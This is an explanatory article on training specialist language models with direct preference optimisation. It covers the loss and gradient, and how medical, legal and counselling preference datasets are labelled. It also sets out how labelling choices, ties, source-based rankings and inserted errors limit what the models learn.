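# Aligning specialist language models with expert preference pairs, and how labelling quality limits the result

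## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from one?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large, general collection of writing, then train it further for a particular use. A language model adapted to one specialism, such as radiology or contract law, is a domain model. One common way to train a domain model uses preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two outputs and a label that marks one output as better. The better output is called "preferred" or "chosen", and the other "dispreferred" or "rejected". Preference tuning is any training that uses such comparisons. Most of the evidence on domain models concerns one method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

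In an invented example of a preference pair, a family doctor is treating a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She has a simple urinary infection, and the doctor plans to prescribe three days of trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The doctor asks a model whether anything needs to change, and the model produces two answers. The cautious answer warns that this antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding, and it proposes a different antibiotic or a clotting test within a few days. The reassuring answer gives the correct dose, sensible advice about fluids and a tidy list of warning signs, but it also says that such a short course does not affect warfarin. The reassuring answer reads better, but a clinical pharmacist marks the cautious one as preferred because the false claim about warfarin could put the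 patient in hospital.

### Why a specialism might use comparisons

The pharmacist could have written a model answer herself, but comparing is usually quicker. Rafailov and colleagues favour learning from preferences partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average, while grading one comparison took over an hour. These comparisons were used to evaluate models, but comparisons for training should take a similar amount of time. An expert could therefore judge several pieces of work in the time it takes to produce one. An hour or more of a lawyer's time for a single label is still expensive, which helps to explain why expert datasets tend to be small.

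Shorter texts take less time to rank, but a pair can still take several minutes. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who ranked pairs of long answers about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers. A plain ranking took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, presumably spent mostly on careful reading.

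The other reason is that many specialist answers cannot be checked automatically. A program can test whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how developers reward a model directly for passing. A program cannot check an answer to the warfarin question unless somebody first writes down what a safe answer must contain. Patwardhan and colleagues used expert comparison as their main measure because their tasks were too complex to grade automatically. Some specialist questions, such as those in medical licensing exams, do come with an answer key, so a developer can use them without asking experts for preferences.

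### Imitation, and the longer route through a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. It needs only the cautious answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example output and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives to that output, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

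averaged over the examples. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training makes each token of the cautious answer more likely in its place. Nothing in the formula refers to the reassuring answer. The model may come to produce that answer less often as a side effect, but no term pushes it away from the false sentence about warfarin.

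Preference tuning supplies that push. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes through a reward model, which is a second model trained on preference pairs to score outputs. Experts have supplied comparisons and no scores, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It says that the chance of one output being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

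$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the experts' labels most probable.

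This is a strong assumption because it puts every answer to a prompt on a single scale and treats a label that goes against the scale as chance. Suppose a cardiologist and a pharmacist disagree about the warfarin question because one cares more about strokes and the other about bleeding. Bradley–Terry cannot represent that difference, so it produces one compromise score for each answer.

With a reward model in hand, the developer lets the language model write outputs, scores them, and adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Left unchecked, this can carry the model off into odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model:

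$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the reference model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable, and they developed DPO to avoid most of it.

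### The DPO loss

The derivation is short, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, works through every line. For any given scores, the penalised objective has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the score through the model itself. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability for an output divided by the reference model's. Then

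$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

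The symbols are:

- $x$, the prompt
- $y_w$ and $y_l$, the preferred and the dispreferred output ("winner" and "loser")
- $\rho$, the ratio of an output's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$
- $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, with weights $\theta$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, normally the same model as it stood after SFT
- $\beta$, the strength of the tie to the reference model
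- $\sigma$, the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\log$, the natural logarithm
- $\mathbb{E}$, the average over all pairs in the dataset

Each ratio compares the model's current probability for an output with the reference model's. The expression inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is positive when training has made the preferred output more probable relative to the dispreferred one.

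The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the weights, has two parts. Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket makes the preferred output more likely and the dispreferred output less likely, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the size of that update. This factor equals the probability that the model, read as a reward model, currently gives to the reverse of the labelled order. A pair therefore has a large effect on the weights if the model orders it against the label, and little effect if the model already matches the label by a wide margin. This is sensible if the labels are right, but a wrong label has more effect the more strongly the model favours the correct order.

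### One update in numbers

Before training starts, the model and the reference model are identical. Both ratios equal one, so for every pair the margin is zero, the modelled preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Suppose that after an update, the log-probability of the cautious answer is 0.5 higher than under the reference model, and that of the reassuring answer is 1.5 lower. The cautious answer is now about 1.6 times as probable as before, and the reassuring answer about a fifth as probable. The two changes differ by 2.0, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is $0.1 \times 2.0 = 0.2$. The modelled preference probability is $\sigma(0.2)$, about 0.55. The loss has fallen only from 0.69 to $-\log 0.55$, about 0.60, even though the model's behaviour on this pair has changed quite a lot.

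Other values of $\beta$ read the same change differently. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on clinical tasks. For the update above, those values give:

| $\beta$ | Margin | Modelled preference probability | Loss | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
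| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The modelled probability reaches 0.9 when the margin is about 2.2. That takes a relative change in log-probability of 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Values of $\beta$ are comparable only within one version of the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives $\beta = 5$, which would be extreme in the formula above, but its version divides each log-probability by the length of the output. If both answers in the example were 100 tokens long, the difference of 2.0 would shrink to 0.02 per token, and $\beta = 5$ would give a margin of 0.1.

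The modelled preference probability reflects how much the model has shifted towards the preferred answer relative to the reference model, not the chance that it will write that answer. Suppose the reference model gave the preferred, cautious answer a log-probability of −230 and the reassuring answer −200. If training raises the cautious answer's log-probability by 22 relative to the reassuring answer's, the loss falls to about 0.1, but the reassuring answer is still some 3,000 times as probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes the general point that when the reference model disfavours the preferred output, a model can reach a low loss and still favour the dispreferred one. The margin can also grow while both outputs lose probability, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes.

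*MedLLM* (2026) reported a similar result after applying DPO to medical question answering with a model of about 0.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The log-probability margin between correct and incorrect answers widened sharply, while accuracy hardly changed. Larger models may well behave differently, but a falling DPO loss is poor evidence that a model has learned any medicine.

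### What the loss leaves out

The pharmacist had a definite reason for her label, but the formula doesn't include it. The cautious answer was also shorter, contained no list and recommended a test. From this pair alone, training could push the model towards any of those features. Developers rely on a large number of pairs to separate the drug interaction from incidental differences between the answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that many annotation protocols deliberately leave the criteria unstated, especially with domain experts, and expect a reward model to learn them from the choices. This depends heavily on the choices being consistent and on there being enough of them. Recording the reasons as well need not take much longer. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and say why, as well as ranking the two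 answers, the average time rose from 419 to 455 seconds, or 9%. Those annotators were not working in a clinical or legal specialism, so the figure may not apply there.

A preference pair also doesn't record how serious the mistake is. A pair whose dispreferred output could kill somebody carries the same label as one whose dispreferred output has a clumsy opening, and at the start of training both get the same factor of 0.5. If twelve pharmacists labelled every pair, a split of eleven to one would imply a wider gap under Bradley–Terry than seven to five. But that gap would measure how far the pharmacists agree, not how much harm the answer could do, and all twelve could agree about a pair that differs only by a comma. Some variants of DPO use the strength of a preference. Offset DPO, which Lambert describes, requires a larger margin where the preference is stronger, and *Uncertainty-Normalized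 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines margins of this kind with a scale learned for each prompt. Both need somebody to have recorded how strong each preference is.

The loss also doesn't include the location of the mistake, because it uses one total for each output. The pharmacist objected to a single sentence, but the label counts against the whole reassuring answer, including its correct dose and sensible advice about fluids. This matters more as outputs get longer, since a legal memorandum can have one wrong citation in six otherwise sound pages. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) is one of several attempts to work with units smaller than the whole output, and it scores the risk of individual tokens.

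### How developers use DPO now

DPO has become a routine middle stage in training general-purpose models. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern recipe, and *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models trained with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) scored 66.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, DPO lowered the model's score from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0.

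Experts contributed little to those pairs. The Olmo team took the preferred output from a strong model and the dispreferred output from a much weaker one. The Jais team built more than 200,000 pairs with an LLM judge, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

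DPO is more practical for a hospital or a law firm because a small team can run it. It works on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model to build and no new outputs to generate during training. Savage and colleagues used a single graphics processor and fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, starting each time from a model that had already been through SFT. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing as SFT. For summaries of hospital discharge notes, a thousand training steps took about 160 minutes instead of 50. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated setting for psychiatric consultations, trains a model to grade the consultations. Where its grading was uncertain, the developers showed clinicians the original material with five candidate evaluations, and turned the clinicians' judgements into pairs for DPO.

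## How are expert preference datasets built?

In the warfarin example, a pharmacist read two answers and chose one. For many domain-model datasets, experts do less. A language model may rank the outputs before an expert confirms the order, or a few experts may check a sample of machine-labelled pairs. Developers use terms such as "expert-verified" quite loosely, so the only way to know what a label means is to find out how the team produced it.

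### Prompts and candidate outputs

Most teams take their prompts from existing material. For *ProMedical* (2026), Geng, Huang and colleagues began with 823,703 items from nine public medical datasets, including licensing-exam questions and online consultations. They removed near-duplicates, had a language model rate each item's difficulty from 0 to 10, and kept the 51,990 items rated from 5 to 9 as prompts. JurisCQAD, the legal dataset in *From Query to Counsel* (2026), contains more than 43,000 questions derived from real users' queries. All of them date from after China's 2021 Civil Code, so that the answers refer to current law.

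The choice of questions limits what a model can learn from the pairs. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accepted a question about Chinese law only if it came with a reference answer. This makes the outputs easier to check, but it probably excludes many questions on which competent lawyers disagree.

The team then needs at least two outputs for each prompt. It can sample them from the model it is training (on-policy outputs), so that the pairs contain mistakes this model actually makes. It can also collect outputs from other models. Huang and colleagues used about 30, ranging from 3 billion parameters to a trillion, to get a wide variety of legal errors. For a maths tutor, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) combined remarks by human tutors with outputs from GPT-4o and two much smaller Llama models. GPT-4o's prompt included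 the rubric (the written criteria for judging an output), but the Llama models' prompts did not. In a mixture like this, the preferred output often comes from the stronger model, so the label partly reflects which model wrote the text.

### Who counts as an expert, and what they see

Licensed legal professionals reviewed the answers in *From Query to Counsel*, while Huang and colleagues hired five master's students in law. These students can check whether an answer quotes a statute correctly, but they may be weaker judges of a draft indictment, which is also one of the tasks. *PATS* (2026), a study of tutoring styles, recruited 120 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The study filtered for teachers with a degree and fluent English, and paid them £9 an hour.

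How a team presents a pair can also affect the label. People may favour whichever text they read first, so *PATS* randomised the order of the two conversations. It also included a few pairs with an obvious answer, to catch inattentive readers. It asked the teachers which conversation gave the better learning experience overall, and let them decide what that meant. A rubric narrows the judgement and should make it easier for two people to agree, but a point that the rubric's author forgot may then have no influence on the label.

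### Ties, repeated labels and discarded pairs

The DPO loss cannot represent a tie. If experts have to choose between two answers they cannot separate, their choice is close to random, but the dataset records it like any other label. This is one source of label noise, meaning labels that randomly name the wrong output as better. Some teams let experts avoid the choice. *PATS* offered a "No Preference" option but discouraged teachers from using it unless they could not decide. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), annotators could mark both responses as good or both as poor.

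Collecting several labels for the same pair shows how much annotators agree, but it uses expert time that could go to new pairs. *PATS* collected at least three judgements per pair, though it used them to evaluate tutors, not to train one. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* compromised by having each annotator judge responses from ten dialogues, five of which were the same for everyone.

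Many teams also discard pairs whose outputs received similar scores. This is reasonable because a small gap is weak evidence that one output is better, but expert judgement adds most on close pairs, and a model trained without them mainly learns coarse differences. The annotators in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* spent most of their time on close pairs. They judged every pair whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, about ten per dialogue, and only three to five pairs with a larger gap. Scores ranged from 0.025 to 4.55, so a gap of 0.5 is fairly small.

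### Choosing between live outputs: Eeyore

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) built a model that plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise on it. They first trained it on 1,933 machine-made preference pairs, in which the worse reply came from a deliberately altered patient profile. They then recruited ten mental health professionals through Prolific, some of them experienced counsellors and others senior students of clinical psychology.

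Each professional chatted with the model, which played a depressed person with a randomly chosen profile listing symptoms, their severity and some personal details. At every turn, the professional saw two replies and picked the one closer to what a real person with that profile would say, or marked them as equally good or equally bad. The conversation then continued with the chosen reply, or with a random one of the two after a tie. Each professional completed at least three conversations, all with different profiles.

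This produced 317 judgements. The professionals clearly preferred one reply in 82.0% of them, and rated both replies equally good in 16.1% and equally bad in 1.9%. Liu and colleagues then removed low-confidence judgements and kept 250 pairs for a final round of DPO. Since 82.0% of 317 is 260, they must have dropped about ten clear choices as well as the ties.

These labels are very direct, because a professional made each choice personally, about replies the model had just produced, with the whole conversation in view. The weakness is that nobody checks the choices. Each pair comes from one person's conversation, which a second expert would not normally see, so mistakes and personal theories about how depression sounds go straight into the training data. Ten people supplied about 25 pairs each on average, which is enough for one person's unusual opinion to matter.

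The professionals also could not correct a fault that both replies shared. They could mark both as equally bad, but DPO cannot use that judgement. If the model never avoids a painful question convincingly, for example, choosing between its replies will not teach it to do so.

### Confirming a machine's ranking: LegalRewardBench

Reading long legal answers takes time, so Huang and colleagues had a machine rank them before any student saw a pair. Their procedure has four steps:

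1. Rubric: annotators with legal training write down what a good answer to the question must contain, using the reference answer and their own legal knowledge.
2. Automatic scoring: simple rules score the tasks with checkable answers. A predicted prison sentence, for example, starts at 100 points and loses one for every month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores all other answers from 0 to 100 against the rubric.
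3. Pair selection: the team pairs two answers if the better one scores at least 10% higher and is in the top half of all answers to that question.
4. Human verification: one law student compares the two answers, and the pair survives only if the student prefers the same answer as the machine.

One of the published pairs concerns a company that has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric requires a written demand, a surcharge of 3% a day that cannot exceed the original fine, and an application to the court within three months. The preferred answer gives the surcharge and its limit correctly. The dispreferred answer has a similar structure but describes the surcharge only as some proportion of the fine. Neither answer mentions the three-month deadline, so the preferred answer is incomplete even though the label is correct.

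The students worked from written instructions. They had to judge the final answers first and look at the reasoning only if those were close. They could depart from the rubric if one answer contained a serious professional error. They could use a language model to understand a long question, but not to analyse the candidate answers. Verification took 560 hours and left 1,331 pairs, or about 25 minutes for each remaining pair.

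Requiring the machine and the student to agree removes many errors. Suppose each gets 15% of pairs wrong, independently of the other. Both would be right on about 72% of pairs and both wrong on about 2%, so only about 3% of the labels kept would be wrong. The benefit shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because both follow a rubric that omits a point of law.

On the writing tasks, the students could also read the machine's reasons for its scores, because the background documents were long. This makes the second opinion less independent. Huang and colleagues ran a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs. Agreement was around 80% both between students and between students and the machine, and on the writing tasks both figures were at least 90%. Reading the machine's reasons may have pushed the students towards the same verdict, but the writing pairs may also have been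 clearer, and the check covered only a few of them.

The filter also removes every pair on which a student disagrees with the machine, even though the student may have noticed something the machine cannot judge. In *MentalHospital*, by contrast, clinicians saw only the cases on which five LLM judges failed to agree on a score. Once a clinician has picked the best assessment, every assessment with the same score counts as preferred, and the rest count as dispreferred. If the scores were 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the clinician chose one of the 4s, that choice could yield six pairs. The method produced 3,823 pairs and reserves clinicians' time for the cases that most need it. However, it can mark an assessment as preferred because its score is right, even if its reasoning is poor and no clinician endorsed it.

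Some legal datasets use LLM judges instead of human labellers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, for a separate dataset with almost the same name. When they rebuilt their pairs with labels from other judges, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. This shows that the labels hardly depend on the choice of judge, but the judges could still make the same legal errors.

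LegalRewardBench is for testing reward models, not training them. For their training experiments, Huang and colleagues made about 39,000 separate pairs. They sampled six answers to each question, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They describe no human verification of these pairs, so the students' work went only into the benchmark.

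### Ranking by source: the heart-failure notes

A team can avoid comparisons by deciding in advance that one kind of text is better than another. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted a small model that turns hurried nursing notes into clear, standard documentation. They took 8,838 notes about patients with heart failure from a public database of intensive-care records.

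Fan and colleagues used three versions of each nursing note, ranked in this order: a rewrite by a GPT model with expert verification, a rewrite by Mistral-7B (the model they were about to train), and the nurse's original. Three versions can form three pairs, which would account for the total of 21,210 pairs from 7,070 notes. Those notes are 80% of the full set, so the team probably kept the others for testing.

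It is unclear what the experts did. The description of the method calls the GPT texts expert-verified, but the list of limitations says the team generated the pairs "without human expert validation". These statements could both be true if experts checked the GPT texts but nobody checked the ranking. Either way, the order within a pair depends on where the texts came from, so nobody had to compare them.

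In an example from Fan and colleagues, the original note gives a PEEP of 7.5, which is the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath. Mistral's rewrite changes this to a peak pressure of 7.5, a different measurement, and turns an inspiratory pressure of 22 into a flow rate. The ranking places Mistral's text above the nurse's, so a preference pair made from the two would mark the text with these errors as preferred. A nurse who compared the texts would probably notice the errors at once.

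A rule that always ranks a rewrite above the original creates a systematic labelling bias. Unlike random mistakes, this bias does not average out as the team adds more pairs. Here it favours tidy prose, even where the tidying has changed a fact.

Other teams have used similar rules. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) modified doctors' replies to be more soothing and marked the modified versions as preferred. *From Query to Counsel* also decided in advance which answer would be preferred, by having a language model write a subtly flawed answer as the dispreferred one. However, the legal professionals reviewed both kinds of answer, so they had a chance to catch a "flawed" answer that was in fact correct.

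### Approving the process: PsyCoPref and ProMedical

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, write that their counselling dataset, PsyCoPref, aligns with the preferences of professional psychotherapists, but GPT-4o labelled all of it. The team collected 26,483 client messages and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, reply to each as a therapist. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, avoidance of harm and support for the client's autonomy, and the team ranked the replies by their average score. For training, the team kept pairs whose averages differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 pairs, and set aside another 2,324 for testing.

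Co-authors from social work and psychiatry helped write the principles before the labelling, and two psychotherapists, hired through a freelance marketplace, judged 200 random pairs afterwards. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. This is decent evidence that most of the labels are right. But all 200 pairs had already passed the filter for a clear gap, so the result doesn't show how accurate the labels are in closer cases. If the same rate held across the training set, a therapist would disagree with about 4,000 of its labels.

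The plain average can also favour a harmful reply. A reply that scores 1 for avoidance of harm and 5 on everything else averages 4.4, so it ranks above a reply that scores 3 throughout. Few therapists would want a harmful reply to be preferred because it was warm and well organised, but a check of 200 pairs might easily miss this problem.

Geng and colleagues designed their ordering to prevent this. The answer with fewer safety violations is preferred, whatever its other merits. If the two are equal on safety, a weighted score for accuracy and completeness decides, and extras such as empathy count only after that. Gemini 3 Pro drafts a separate rubric for each prompt. Medical professionals correct the drafts in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics are then used as examples for the next round. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against each criterion, and its judgements matched those of experts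 93.2% of the time.

The doctors therefore influence far more labels than they could set by hand, but only through two language models. Geng and colleagues attributed about 23% of GPT-4.1's errors to overly permissive criteria on medical risk, and 17% to specialised medical definitions that it interpreted differently from experts. Such errors are likely to recur wherever a similar criterion appears. Because safety comes first in the ordering, one wrong safety verdict can also reverse a pair that GPT-4.1 otherwise judged correctly.

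The table lists the datasets roughly from the most direct expert involvement to the least.

| Dataset | Annotators | Size | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeyore, final stage, Liu and colleagues | 10 mental health professionals | 250 pairs, from 317 judgements | Chose between two live replies |
| Evaluator training data, *MentalHospital* | Five LLM judges, then clinicians | 3,823 pairs | Picked the best of five assessments where the judges disagreed |
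| LegalRewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Scoring rules or Gemini 3.1 Pro, then five law students | 1,331 pairs | Wrote rubrics and confirmed the machine's order |
| JurisCQAD, *From Query to Counsel* | Licensed legal professionals | Over 43,000 questions | Reviewed answers whose order was already fixed |
| Heart-failure notes, Fan and colleagues | None for the order, which follows from the source | 21,210 pairs | Verified the GPT texts, though the paper contradicts itself on validation |
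| ProMedical-Preference-50k, Geng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 51,990 prompts | Corrected batches of machine-written rubrics |
| PsyCoPref, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36,653 pairs | Helped to write the principles and checked 200 pairs |

The number of pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to how much expert judgement went into it. Eeyore's 250 pairs come from 317 expert judgements. PsyCoPref is almost 150 times as large, but the two therapists who checked it made 400 overall judgements, and none of those judgements were used to set the labels.

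## Where do dispreferred outputs come from, and what is wrong with them?

In the warfarin pair, the false claim about the antibiotic is an error that the pharmacist wants the model to avoid, so it belongs in the dispreferred output. A defect is a feature that makes the pair a poor training example, such as the tidy list that appears in only one of the two answers. A good dispreferred output needs to have something wrong with it, and a dangerously wrong answer can work very well.

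*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the preferred outputs affects the trained model more than the quality of the dispreferred ones, but the dispreferred output still determines which difference the model learns from. Dispreferred outputs usually come from the model being trained, from a weaker model, or from deliberately spoiling a correct answer.

### The model's own mistakes

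On-policy outputs contain the model's real mistakes, but finding those mistakes in medicine or law normally takes an expert.

Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, built preference pairs without expert comparisons by choosing a task that a computer can check. They used SFT to teach small models to write a short program for each medical calculation, such as estimating kidney function from a blood test and the patient's age. Each model then wrote programs for questions from its training set, at eleven levels of randomness. Ming and colleagues ran the programs, kept those that crashed or gave a wrong answer, and paired each with the reference program for the same question. This produced about 1,500 pairs. Many of the faulty programs differed from the reference only by a coefficient or a misread value. However, the models had already seen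 the right answers to these questions, so they may make different mistakes on new patients.

Legal reasoning is harder to check. In *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model looked for mistakes in the answers of a small model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The stronger model turned each mistake into a general instruction, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period. It then followed that instruction on other questions to write dispreferred outputs, and wrote a corrected version of each as the preferred output. One observed mistake can produce many pairs this way. Because the method is designed to work without expert annotation, a wrong diagnosis can also affect many pairs.

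### A weaker model's outputs

The Olmo team takes the preferred output from a strong model and the dispreferred output from a much weaker one, so nobody has to search for mistakes. This method treats the weaker model's answer as worse on every prompt, but the weaker model may be worse only on average. On an easy question, both models may well be right.

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, took precautions against this. Their task was to extract the statements on which two texts agree or conflict, or which appear in only one. The texts were news stories and peer reviews, so this is not an expert domain in the usual sense. A one-billion-parameter model supplied the dispreferred outputs. They compared each output with a reference answer and dropped any that were correct, empty or very different in size from the reference. An output that missed items or added false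 ones could differ from the reference by at most a quarter in its number of items, or by one item in short lists. They also aimed for about half of the dispreferred outputs to replace right items with wrong ones, which keeps the total about the same. These checks need a reliable reference for every prompt, and many specialist questions don't have one.

### Errors inserted on purpose

A team that deliberately adds an error to a correct answer knows what the error is, and sometimes exactly where it is. For JurisCQAD, the Chinese legal dataset in *From Query to Counsel*, the researchers prompted a language model to write a flawed answer to each question. The answer had to look reasonable but cite the wrong law, reason badly or leave out essential statutory support. The flaw had to be mild, and the writing fluent and professional. The legal professionals who reviewed the responses were all members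 of the research team.

Their review did not remove a large difference in length. In the 39,163 training pairs, preferred answers average 263.5 tokens and dispreferred ones 193.7, about a quarter shorter. The validation and test pairs show a similar gap. These averages don't show how often the preferred answer is longer, but always picking the longer answer would probably do much better than chance, with no knowledge of the law. The prompt may be partly responsible, since leaving out statutory support makes an answer shorter. In those cases the answer is shorter because of the error, and the dataset gives no easy way to separate length from error.

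In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained models to read regulations on subjects such as hydrogen storage and report whether a facility complies. To make each dispreferred output, they altered one detail in a correct report and left every other word unchanged. They divided 10,000 training pairs equally among five kinds of alteration. The table gives an example of each kind and the share of such details that a 7-billion-parameter model got wrong.

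| Detail altered | Example | Untrained | DPO with ordinary pairs | DPO with minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 MPa becomes 80 MPa | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Unit | MPa becomes bar | 34% | 19% | 15% |
| Scope | "stationary storage" becomes "all storage systems" | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Obligation | "shall" becomes "should" | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| Condition | "when pressure exceeds 50 MPa" disappears | 26% | 13% | 10% |

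Across all details, the error rate was 28% without training, 15% with ordinary pairs and 11% with minimal changes. The test used documents that the model had not seen in training, but it measured the same five kinds of error that the training pairs contained.

The gradient of the DPO loss helps to explain the improvement. It contains the difference between the gradients for the two outputs, which is a sum over token positions $t$ of

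$$\Delta_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t}),$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is the preferred output's token at position $t$ and $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it. Up to the altered detail, both outputs have the same tokens in the same context, so $\Delta_t$ is exactly zero. At the detail the tokens differ, and $\Delta_t$ is usually large. After it the tokens match again, but the earlier text doesn't, so a small difference remains. When Liu and colleagues measured the gradients, they were on average 3.8 times as large at the altered details as elsewhere. With ordinary pairs, whose dispreferred outputs differed in many arbitrary ways, the ratio was only 1.1.

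Changing only one detail of a correct report can also make the report contradict itself. Suppose the report gives the limit as 70 MPa and concludes that a facility running at 75 MPa exceeds it. If an edit raises only the limit, to 80 MPa, the report still concludes that 75 MPa is too high. A model could learn to avoid that contradiction without checking the regulation.

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite more freely. Using general-purpose data, they had the model they were about to train add factual errors, faulty logic or fabrications to good answers. Most of their experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from outputs individually labelled good or bad, so their results may not carry over exactly. In a direct comparison using DPO, the average score over seven benchmark measures was 64.8 with the original dispreferred outputs and 69.4 with the rewritten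 ones.

### When the dispreferred output is no worse

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. In one reply, the tutor asks the pupil to draw both fractions, and in the other, the tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. Both are good hints, but the dataset marks the second as dispreferred because a smaller model wrote it, so DPO makes the trained model less likely to ask a useful question.

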